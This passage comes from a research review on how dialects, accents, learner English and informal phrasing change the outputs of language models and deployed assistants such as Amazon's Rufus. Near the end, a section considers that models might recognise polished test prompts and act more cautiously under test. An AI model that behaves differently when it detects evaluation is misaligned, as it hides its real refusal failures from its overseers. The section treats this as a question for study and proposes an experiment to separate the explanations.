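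Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and institutions, while many people dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as broken English. They took 260 of the same paired tweets and had a language model rewrite the standard versions in the two Nigerian varieties. They then placed each sentence in a prompt about choosing a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate, and compared adjectives such as "reliable" and "risky" with the score

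q(adjective) = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard English)

where each score is the log-probability of the adjective, averaged over its tokens. For an adjective of one token, a q of 0.69 means that the dialect doubles its probability.

All ten models Abdullah and Orji tested linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the prompt was about tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. They conclude that prestige matters as well as race, since the models treated the two Nigerian varieties differently.

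The problems with the tweets also affect the results for African American English. They affect the Pidgin results less, because the Pidgin was rewritten from the standard versions, and crowdworkers had often already removed the swearing from those. A model could still have exaggerated the Pidgin, as models have when imitating other dialects, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked the sentences for meaning and authenticity.

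Matched guise probing also doesn't measure the replies users receive. Someone who asks a chatbot about a jacket never sees the probability the model assigns to the word "risky". The associations could matter if a landlord used a model to screen messages from applicants, but Abdullah and Orji did not test screening decisions.

In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican, Irish and Scottish English, and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. The raters found more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension in replies to the less prestigious varieties. According to Abdullah and Orji, GPT-4 understood the text better than GPT-3.5, but its stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher. However, the texts had been written for other purposes and were not matched across varieties, so they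 may have differed in subject and tone as well as dialect.

### Judgments of accent and fluency

Speech makes it easier to check comprehension separately, because a researcher can compare the model's transcript with what the person said. Researchers at the University of Washington did this with four models: Qwen 3 Omni, which is open, GPT-Audio 1.5 from OpenAI, and the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Qazinform's *AI models rank English accents differently, raising fairness concerns* reports that the models rated identical content in five accents on a seven-point scale, in job interviews, conference presentations and tests of spoken English. American and British speakers scored highest, Indian speakers scored in the middle, and Chinese and Nigerian speakers generally scored lowest.

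The models could transcribe all the accents accurately, yet in their explanations they described some Chinese and Nigerian speakers as difficult to understand. A human examiner might reasonably say this after straining to follow a speaker, but the transcripts suggest that the models had no such trouble. The researchers suggest that the models learned the judgment from training data, in which people often describe accented speakers this way.

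The models rated both delivery and content, but Qazinform does not report the two separately. This matters because a test of spoken English may reasonably score pronunciation, but an accent shouldn't affect the content score. The gaps were larger with recordings of 52 people than with computer-generated voices. The generated voices may therefore understate the bias, but real speakers also differ in pace, hesitation and recording quality, which generated voices can keep constant.

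*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares models' spoken replies to speakers with six accents. The model LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful advice to speakers with a southern British accent and its least helpful to those with an eastern European one, a difference of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the difference was only 0.14. Tone hardly varied, and 88 percent of the respectfulness comparisons were ties. The effect on helpfulness is uncertain, because no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English when an LLM judge instead picked the best and worst replies from each group.

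If the effect is real, users would have difficulty noticing it. A polite but less useful reply doesn't make it obvious that something is wrong, as a mocking one does, and the user has nothing to compare it with.

*VIBE* (2026) measures how much a model's responses shift with the speaker's accent, using a normalized form of total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of responses of type i for two groups. If a model recommends one course of study to 60 percent of speakers with one accent and 50 percent of speakers with another, and a second course to everyone else, the distance is 0.1. In a test with 24 speakers of English as a second language, the average normalized score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing job candidates, the lowest of the five tasks. The low score for reviewing candidates doesn't necessarily contradict the Washington results for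 job interviews, because the two studies measure different things. A model could recommend the same candidates regardless of accent while giving some of them lower marks for delivery. A high score in *VIBE* doesn't necessarily indicate harm, since two different pieces of advice can be equally good.

Written language can prompt similar judgments. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared parallel emails by native speakers and learners of Japanese. Human raters scored the learners' emails lower for fluency, status (the writer's social standing) and solidarity (how close the reader feels to the writer). The gap in fluency was about twice as large as the other two.

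All six LLM judges favored native writers too, although they understated the gap in solidarity. They also scored learners differently depending on their first language, which the human raters did not do. Developers often check an LLM judge by measuring how closely it agrees with people, but on these emails, a judge that agreed perfectly would have reproduced the raters' prejudice against learners.

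## Polished test questions and the messages people send

Native speakers of standard English don't write like benchmarks either. Here is an invented test question beside an invented message to a shop's assistant:

| Test question | Message |
|---|---|
| A jacket's care label gives a maximum of 30°C. Which wash is suitable? (1) Delicates, 30°C (2) Cottons, 40°C (3) Cottons, 60°C (4) Towels, 90°C | hi got the jacket monday and theres already a mark on the sleve, can it go in with towels? also need to send the other one back |

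The message has no features of dialect or learner English, but it contains a typo and two requests. It leaves out what made the mark, how hot the towel wash is, and what "the other one" refers to. It also has no list of options, and several replies would be good.

### Unedited requests

*RealSWE* (2026) measures this difference for programming. It compares 718 user-written coding requests with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which a model repairs or extends real software. About 88 percent of the users' requests gave as little detail as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with only 7 percent of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems often included steps to reproduce the fault or details of the software environment. The wording also differed, with 85 percent of Verified problems and all Pro problems written formally.

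*RealSWE* infers that benchmarks probably overstate how well models handle real coding requests. That is plausible, but a coding model can often recover missing details by reading or running the program, while a model answering a shop's customers can't look at the sleeve they are asking about.

Real prompts can be long. According to *Search Arena* (2025), prompts in WildChat average about ten times the length of those people send to chatbots that search the web. Pasted material seems to be a large part of the reason. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's 200 longest prompts were mostly coding requests, writing tasks with pasted text, and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

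Some messages also depend on earlier ones. *WildChat* (2024) reports an average of 2.52 exchanges per conversation. Among 171 prompts about security and privacy, 10 made sense only in context. A benchmark that starts a new conversation for each question has no such prompts.

Most benchmarks also assume that each question has one right answer. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model classified 75 percent of 500 short English prompts from WildChat as having more than one valid answer. The effect of phrasing is therefore hard to measure on real messages, because two different replies to the same request may both be fine.

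WildChat is not a representative sample of chatbot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) explains that people received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The later data also contains sudden spikes in activity, and much of that activity is not real conversation. So the log shows what unedited messages look like, but not how common each kind is elsewhere.

### Rewording whole benchmarks

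In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores depend on the exact wording of benchmark questions. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one five times without changing the answer options. Thirty-four models then answered the original and all five paraphrases of each question.

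On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the six versions of a question for 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Unlike the flip rate defined earlier, this figure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, and it covers six versions instead of two, which gives a model more chances to change its answer. Random sampling can't explain the changes, since the researchers always took the model's most probable token.

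Accuracy usually fell when questions were paraphrased. On the original MMLU questions, 28 models scored above their usual range for the paraphrases, five scored within it, and one scored below it. Average accuracy was about 59 percent on the original questions and 54 percent on both the first and fifth paraphrases. This suggests a loss of about 5 points, although the original and paraphrase averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

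The ranking of the models barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95 percent of model pairs kept their order. Such high agreement is unsurprising because the models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and a change of a few points rarely reverses such large differences. A company could still rely on the benchmark to choose between a strong model and a weak one, but not to predict how often users would get a wrong answer.

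Six of the 34 models have almost identical scores on each benchmark, all close to 25 percent. A model that always picked the same option number would produce this pattern, and it would also be perfectly consistent. This probably helps explain why the less accurate small models tended to be more consistent, which puzzled the researchers. It also means the models really answering the questions changed their answers more often than the average suggests.

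Some of the paraphrases may have damaged the questions. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to avoid negations and to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Avoiding negations is risky when a question asks which statement is not true. Completing fragments is risky in HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best continuation of an unfinished description, because the paraphrase could supply its own ending.

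Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases. They argue instead that the paraphrases must be sound because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added versions. Bad paraphrases would produce the same pattern, since adding a version can't lower that number. The equal scores on the first and fifth paraphrases don't show that they are sound either, since both could be equally damaged.

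A loss under paraphrasing can also mean that the original score was too high. If the benchmark was in a model's training data, the model may have memorized answers to the original wording. Lunardi and colleagues found that older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, tended slightly to show losses in more models, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) wasn't significant. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also reports lower accuracy on paraphrased ARC questions for two models with 7 billion parameters, and discusses memorization as a possible cause. Users would still get worse answers than the benchmark score suggests, but making the model less sensitive to wording wouldn't help if it could never solve the problem.

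### Adding a conversation before the question

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, left the questions unchanged and added other messages around them. They tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on two mathematics benchmarks, a set of health questions called HealthBench, and StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

Before asking each health or safety question, a program simulated a conversation with a user. It varied the user's first language, education, health insurance and manner. An assertive user might open with "Straight to the point", and a hesitant one with "Sorry to bother you." On all four benchmarks, a separate procedure added one distracting message, such as a wrong answer, a loosely related fact or "Are you sure?"

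The main score is the degradation rate, the share of originally correct answers that became incorrect:

degradation rate = P(wrong after the change | right before it)

When the simulated conversations varied first language or manner, this rate reached 12.5 percent on StrongReject and exceeded 17 percent on HealthBench. The distracting messages caused rates above 15 percent in every model family. Flip rates, which also count answers that improved, were even higher. The GPT-5 models outperformed the Gemini models both with and without the added messages, but Mistral's largest model was less stable than its smaller ones. OpenAI created HealthBench, so its models may have an advantage there.

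It's hard to know how much of this instability the added messages caused, because Kondrup and colleagues report no baseline from rerunning the unchanged questions. They used a temperature of 0.7, at which some right answers turn wrong on a rerun anyway. Averaging over five runs, as they did, makes the rate more precise but doesn't remove this effect.

The *StabilityBench* results for non-native speakers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they reflect models' reactions to context more than their ability to understand learner English. The simulator chose from 18 first languages, three for each of six racial and ethnic categories used in the United States, from Navajo and Samoan to Korean and German. English wasn't among them, so there was no matching conversation with a native speaker. The test compared a question asked after a conversation with the same question asked alone, and any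 conversation might have changed the answer. The program put the first language into the opening message, while education and manner shaped every message the simulated user sent. The benchmark question stayed in its original English.

### Rigid scoring as an explanation

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for the instructions. The questions stayed the same, but the templates differed in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers.

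A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, without letting it write a reply. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and an LLM judge compared it with the key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with 12 templates and so small a deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

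Rankings also became more stable. Among four open models on ARC, the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. An LLM judge wasn't always necessary, since on a mathematics benchmark, a carefully written program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

The objection applies to part of Lunardi and colleagues' results. They took the model's first token as its answer, which penalizes a model that begins with anything other than the option number. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66 percent on ARC in their tests, against 83 percent with Hua and colleagues' judge. The two sets of ARC questions differ somewhat, but rigid scoring is a likely cause of a gap that large, so some of Llama's changed answers may be changes of format. Gemma-2-9B scored about 90 percent in both studies, so the scoring method seems to have made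 little difference for that model. Lunardi and colleagues also kept the instructions the same across paraphrases, which avoids the specific problem Hua and colleagues found.

More flexible scoring doesn't eliminate the instability either. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27 percent of the questions, some of the 12 templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48 percent.

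Some of those differences may be mistakes by the people checking the answers. If each verdict had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 11 percent of stable questions would appear unstable across 12 verdicts (1 − 0.99¹²). But the models always chose their most probable token, so sampling can't explain the rest. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that changing the template rarely changes a model's average score, in which gains and losses cancel out. Their evidence that it doesn't affect individual answers is much weaker, and they didn't test typing errors, missing details or unusual grammar.

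Scoring is also unlikely to explain the degradation on HealthBench and StrongReject, where Kondrup and colleagues already used an LLM judge. Random variation could still explain it.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

The clearest evidence of a gap between tests and use comes from a randomized trial led by researchers at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to consult a chatbot. The control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

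Doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the correct course of action. When given the full text of a scenario, a model almost always named a relevant condition. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage, in percent.

| Model | Model alone | During the chat | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | below 34.5 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | below 34.5 |
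| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | below 34.5 |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants with a chatbot did so in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, about the same as the control group.

The table lets us roughly divide the gap in naming relevant conditions into two parts. On average, the rate falls from 95 percent for the models alone to 69 percent during the chats, a loss of 26 points. At least another 34 points are lost between the chat and the participant's answer. So more than half of the gap arose after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

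The participants' messages are mainly relevant to the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt the chatbot to list other causes. One participant seems to have withheld information to test the chatbot.

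The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a term in the message that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other cases, the model first named the right condition, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference could come from the wording or from random sampling.

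The second loss comes more from how participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were relevant, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the chatbot's. The scoring makes this loss look somewhat larger, because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer and a longer list is more likely to include one.

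The trial didn't compare fluent and non-fluent versions of the same message, so it can't show how much grammar or spelling mattered. It supports the view that missing information causes much of the worse performance, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with learner English. Real patients might leave out different things, since they wouldn't have a written description of their symptoms to read. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

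Conventional tests didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it gave a correct answer for the matching scenario.

### Simulated users

Since trials like this are expensive, developers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to people's. The simulated patients' choices of what to do were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

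Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined the same practice for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. They used the retail part of τ-Bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. In these tasks, a customer asks for changes to an order and the agent makes them in a shop's database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything required.

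The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had assigned the levels based on how many of five attempts the agent completed successfully with a simulated customer.

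With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The simulated average for these tasks is 50 percent by design, so simulation looks fairly accurate overall. But it was wrong in opposite directions at different levels. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of Americans. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60 percent, it succeeded with 39.0 percent. Seshadri and colleagues summarize these errors as

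calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where the two terms are the success rates at difficulty level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points.

Part of this comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that fails in all five attempts may still succeed occasionally, so its true simulated success rate is probably above zero. Each level also has only three tasks, so one unusual task can have a large effect.

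The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of attempts by white speakers of standard American English and 39.4 percent by Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American English.

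Only people aged 18 to 34 took part outside the United States, so the table covers that age group.

| Group | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, standard English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, African American English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

The differences between countries weren't statistically significant, but the agent may still have served participants from some countries better than others. With about 40 participants in each group, each doing four tasks, a real difference of 5 points could easily go undetected.

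The evidence also doesn't establish that phrasing caused the dialect gap. Participants reported their own dialect, but Seshadri and colleagues don't say how many dialect features appeared in the messages. Participants may have copied words from the task instructions or shifted toward standard English. The largest difference was in attempts where the agent took the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item. This happened in 39.0 percent of attempts by speakers of African American English and 25.2 percent by speakers of standard English. The agent may have misread a correct message, or the participant may have given the wrong detail. Rewriting the same messages in standard English and sending them to the agent again would help distinguish these explanations.

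Simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of their turns, compared with 19.9 percent for people, and asked questions about twice as often. They also seem to have followed their instructions more closely. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulated customers.

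*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supports this with a larger comparison of 31 simulators against 451 people on 165 τ-Bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less when something went wrong. Giving simulated customers a dialect would therefore leave much of this difference in place.

### Polish as a sign of a test

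If test prompts and real messages look different, a model could learn to tell them apart. Based on the counts in *RealSWE*, a simple rule that labeled every sparse request "real" and every detailed one "test" would correctly classify about 90 percent of an equal mix of benchmark problems and users' requests. Yang's probes, described earlier, also detected information about phrasing in a model's hidden states just before it answers.

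This shows that the cue is available, but none of the experiments described here measured whether models use it to recognize tests. The possibility matters most for safety tests, because a model that behaved more cautiously when it recognized a test would appear safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in polished English and 90 percent of the same requests in hurried messages. A benchmark of polished prompts would give a failure rate of 1 percent, when the rate for hurried messages is 10 percent.

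The same gap could arise even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If developers mostly train a model to refuse well-written harmful requests, it may fail to recognize badly written ones. The reward model that Mire and colleagues tested preferred a harmful reply when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" but not when it was the standard version, and this could happen without the model detecting a test.

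An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the phrasing and the apparent setting independently. Researchers would write each harmful request in both polished and hurried English, then place each version in what looks like a test and in what looks like a customer's conversation. If refusals depended on the setting, the model would be responding to signs of a test. If they depended on the phrasing in both settings, the likelier cause would be safety training that covers too little ordinary writing.

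*StabilityBench* can't settle this, because the harmful requests in StrongReject kept their original wording. Its safety results are also uncertain because GPT-4o-mini, which checked whether the altered prompts still posed the same task, approved only 35 percent of those from StrongReject. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to GPT-4o-mini refusing to judge harmful text.

Safety tests can use real messages instead. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* tested nine current models on questions from WildChat. These prompts are less polished than benchmark questions, but WildChat has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

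## Phrasing failures in deployed assistants

Most of the experiments described so far gave text directly to a language model. In a product, other programs usually process a message before the model answers it. One may classify the request, and another may search for relevant documents. Filters may also block the message or the reply. Any of these can make errors on unusual phrasing, so a product can fail on a message that its language model would have handled correctly.

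### The steps between message and answer

If every step has to go right, the chance of a good answer is the product of the steps' success rates:

P(good answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a product has five steps, and each handles 99 percent of standard messages and 97 percent of dialect messages correctly. If the steps fail independently and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the product answers 95 percent of standard messages well but only 86 percent of dialect messages, so a gap of 2 points at each step becomes 9 points overall. These numbers are invented, and in practice a later step may catch an earlier mistake, such as when a good model detects that the search results don't answer the question.

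Amazon says that a router in Rufus chooses between several models depending on the type of query, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a custom model trained on the store's own information. Rufus also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches for relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. Dubey's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic* describes another component, a "query planner" that classifies each message and improves the search. According to HKU SPACE's copy of the full post, the planner has to identify what the customer wants from either keywords or a conversational question. Rufus can't start its answer until the planner finishes, which must happen within 300 milliseconds.

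The table follows "this here jacket machine washable?" through such a chain. The order of the steps and everything in the last column are hypothetical.

| Step | Has Amazon described it? | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No | Blocks the message as offensive |
| Query planner | Yes | Takes the message for keywords because it has no verb |
| Router | Yes | Picks a model meant for product searches |
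| Search | Yes | Looks for washable jackets and ignores the product page |
| Answering model | Yes | Presents the search results as the answer |
| Output filter | No | Blocks a correct reply |

Rufus replied with links to other jackets. A mistake by the planner would explain this, since a shopper looking for a washable jacket might also type "jacket machine washable" into a search box. Every later step could then work as designed and the shopper would still get the wrong answer.

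This kind of classification matters more now that Amazon has replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which launched in May 2026 and answers questions typed into the store's main search bar. Shoppers previously had to click an icon to reach the assistant, which showed that they wanted to talk to it. An Amazon vice president quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push* said that the structure of a search triggers the AI answers, while simple queries such as "pants" lead to ordinary listings. If the system relies on standard sentence structure to recognize a question, some dialect speakers and learners may never reach the assistant.

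### The audit of Amazon Rufus

Harvey and colleagues started with 30 prompts that Amazon had published, some as suggestions and some as examples of what shoppers had asked. Six were about a particular product, three were about the shopper's own orders, and the rest were general, such as what to consider when buying headphones. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based rewriting program, produced versions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singapore English. The researchers then made all six versions of each prompt, including the standard one, progressively less formal:

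1. They kept the version as it was.
2. They removed the capital letters.
3. They also removed the punctuation.
4. They also added typing errors, such as doubled, missing or swapped letters.

This gave 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's mobile app. They scored each reply for unsureness (asking for clarification or claiming not to have the information) and incorrectness. For a question about a product, a correct reply had to point to relevant text on the product's page. One incorrect reply came from a typing error that turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", which Rufus described as having a vintage look.

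The table shows which dialects had significantly worse results than standard English, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Dialect | More unsure replies | More incorrect replies |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | not reported as significant | p < 0.01 |
| Indian English | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Singapore English | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Appalachian English | not reported as significant | not reported as significant |
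| Chicano English | not reported as significant | not reported as significant |

The result for Chicano English is weak evidence about its speakers, because many of those prompts were identical to the standard ones. The p-values may also be too small, because the 120 prompts for each dialect were four versions of the same 30 questions. If Rufus fails on a question with capital letters, it will often fail without them too.

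The clearest finding concerns zero copula, the linguistic term for the missing "is" in the jacket question. On questions about a particular product, Rufus answered incorrectly 6 percent of the time when the verb was present (6 of 108 prompts) and 69 percent of the time when it was missing (25 of 36). In those 25 cases, it searched for other products. The 36 prompts are probably nine sentences rewritten at four levels of formality, so they provide less evidence than 36 separate questions would, but such a large difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

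This omission accounts for 25 of the 31 incorrect replies to product questions. At the 6 percent rate, Rufus would have failed on about two of the 36 prompts. Harvey and colleagues note that training Rufus to handle the omission could greatly improve its service for people who write in African American or Singapore English. It would help less with Indian English, where Rufus also gave significantly more incorrect replies but the omission is uncommon.

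The pattern also suggests that the planner is a likelier cause of the failures than the answering model. The models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2024 solved most of the long mathematics problems they were given in African American English, so a capable model should rarely fail on such a short question. However, a small or poorly chosen answering model could also explain the failures.

Harvey and colleagues report that typing errors made the dialect gap worse, but this is less certain. Each combination of dialect and formality had only 30 prompts, so a single reply changes the rate by 3.3 points. Among prompts with typing errors, they report significantly more incorrect replies than for standard English only for Singapore English (p < 0.05). Their overall test across combinations was significant, but it could be significant even if typing errors did equal harm in every dialect.

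The researchers also built an imitation of Rufus from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation had no access to Amazon's products, so they couldn't score its answers for correctness. Across 1,620 prompts, it also gave unsure answers more often when the prompt was in dialect, so a model can produce this problem without a planner or search. The researchers couldn't use the imitation to determine what caused the incorrect product searches.

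The imitation and the real Rufus matched in whether they gave an unsure answer on more than 90 percent of identical prompts. Chance alone could produce that much agreement, since two systems that each gave unsure answers at random 5 percent of the time would match on 90.5 percent of prompts (0.95² + 0.05²).

The audit has other limits. A program produced the dialect prompts. Dialect speakers had checked samples of its output in four of the five dialects but not in Singapore English, which had some of the worst results. The researchers scored the replies themselves and probably knew which dialect each prompt was in.

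The audit also tested a product that keeps changing. Harvey and colleagues don't say when they ran their queries, and Amazon has since announced more than 50 technical upgrades and new features. According to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, Amazon's replacement for Rufus looks very similar in practice. Repeating the 36 prompts would be a quick way to check whether it has the same fault.

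### Search with non-standard queries

A search step can fail on different phrasing from the step that classifies the message. Traditional search engines compare the words in a query with the words in each document, and give rare words more weight. In a simplified version, the weight of a word is

weight = ln(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

Suppose a shop has a million listings, of which 50,000 contain "jacket" and 5,000 contain "washable". The weights are 3.0 for "jacket" and 5.3 for "washable". "Is" appears in nearly every listing and has a weight near zero, so leaving it out does no harm. But if a shopper types "washabel", the query loses its most informative word. A correctly spelled dialect word has the same effect if no listing uses it.

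Newer search systems turn the query and the documents into embeddings and look for the closest match. They can match different words with similar meanings, but they are still sensitive to phrasing. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested two such systems with questions from four datasets. They rewrote questions to be less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical, using a sample of 5,000 for each type of change, and measured how often the answer appeared in the first five passages retrieved.

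On average, this score fell by 16.7 percent of its original value for one system and 13.3 percent for the other. Typing errors lowered it by 18.5 percent and extra politeness by 6.5 percent. The largest relative drop, 40.4 percent, came from informal questions in MS MARCO, a dataset drawn from searches on Microsoft's Bing, but the original score there was only 0.25, so the drop was about 10 percentage points. Typing errors in PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, lowered the score by 27.8 percent from 0.59, or about 16 points.

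Rewriting the questions informally made them about 14 tokens longer on average, so they don't look much like hurried messages, which are often shorter. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Some of the loss may come from the extra words rather than the informality.

Cao and colleagues also report that grammatical changes, made by translating questions into Afrikaans and back, lowered the score the most, by 19.6 percent. In their example, "Which company is HMS Blankney produced by?" became "What company is producing HMS Blankey?" The new question is grammatical but misspells the ship's name, so a failed search would not show that the grammar was the cause. The researchers checked 250 rewrites by hand and found that about 95 percent kept the original answer.

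They also compared complete systems that used search with models that answered from memory. On PopQA, performance fell by an average of 22.5 percent with search and 10.8 percent without it. This supports the idea that a product can be more fragile than its model. They did not test dialects.

Some assistants search only when the model judges that it needs more information, so phrasing can also affect whether they search. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two systems of this kind with questions from six datasets. They had 12 people reword 600 of the questions, twice each. The rewording changed a model's decision about whether to search in up to 55 percent of cases. This figure seems to count a question if either rewording changed the decision, so the rate for a single rewording would be lower.

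A changed decision doesn't always lead to a worse answer, but accuracy fell too. On questions that require combining several facts, the accuracy of one system using the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ fell from 63.4 to 50.6 percent when the questions contained spelling errors. The errors were severe, with one question beginning "Who is ght childer ar the directer". When Jang and colleagues used embedding search instead, the same system scored 59.2 percent on the original questions, 45.8 percent with spelling errors and 43.4 percent with people's rewordings. The last figure is imprecise because people reworded only 100 questions from each dataset, compared with 500 in the main tests, but ordinary rewording may reduce accuracy as much as severe spelling errors.

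Skipping a necessary search is the more dangerous mistake, because the user may get a confident answer that the model never looked up. When queries contained spelling errors, models skipped necessary searches in up to 9.4 percent of cases. A shopper asking how to wash a particular jacket, for example, would get general advice for jackets instead of the instructions for that one.

### Moderation filters

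Many products also check messages and replies with a moderation filter, often a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be offensive or dangerous. If the people who labeled its training examples mistook features of a dialect for rudeness, the filter will learn the same mistake. It can also learn to flag friendly swearing. Harvey and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found training-data filters disproportionately flag text by or about minorities as harmful. The more recent filter tests by Deas and colleagues, described earlier, mostly agree with these findings.

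Those filters select training data, and a filter on live messages could behave differently. Its developer may have set a higher threshold for blocking, and a question about a jacket contains less potentially offensive material than a random web page. The results are a good reason to test live filters on dialect, but they don't give an error rate for any product.

Even a low error rate adds up over a conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless messages in standard English and 3 percent in dialect, independently each time. Over ten messages, about 10 percent of standard English speakers would have at least one message blocked, compared with about 26 percent of dialect speakers. An auditor might also mistake a block for a failure by the model, because the user often sees only a generic refusal. To distinguish the two, a developer needs to record which step stopped the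 message.

Filters can also fail to block something harmful, and some evidence suggests that models' own safety training holds less well under unusual phrasing.

### Medical messages

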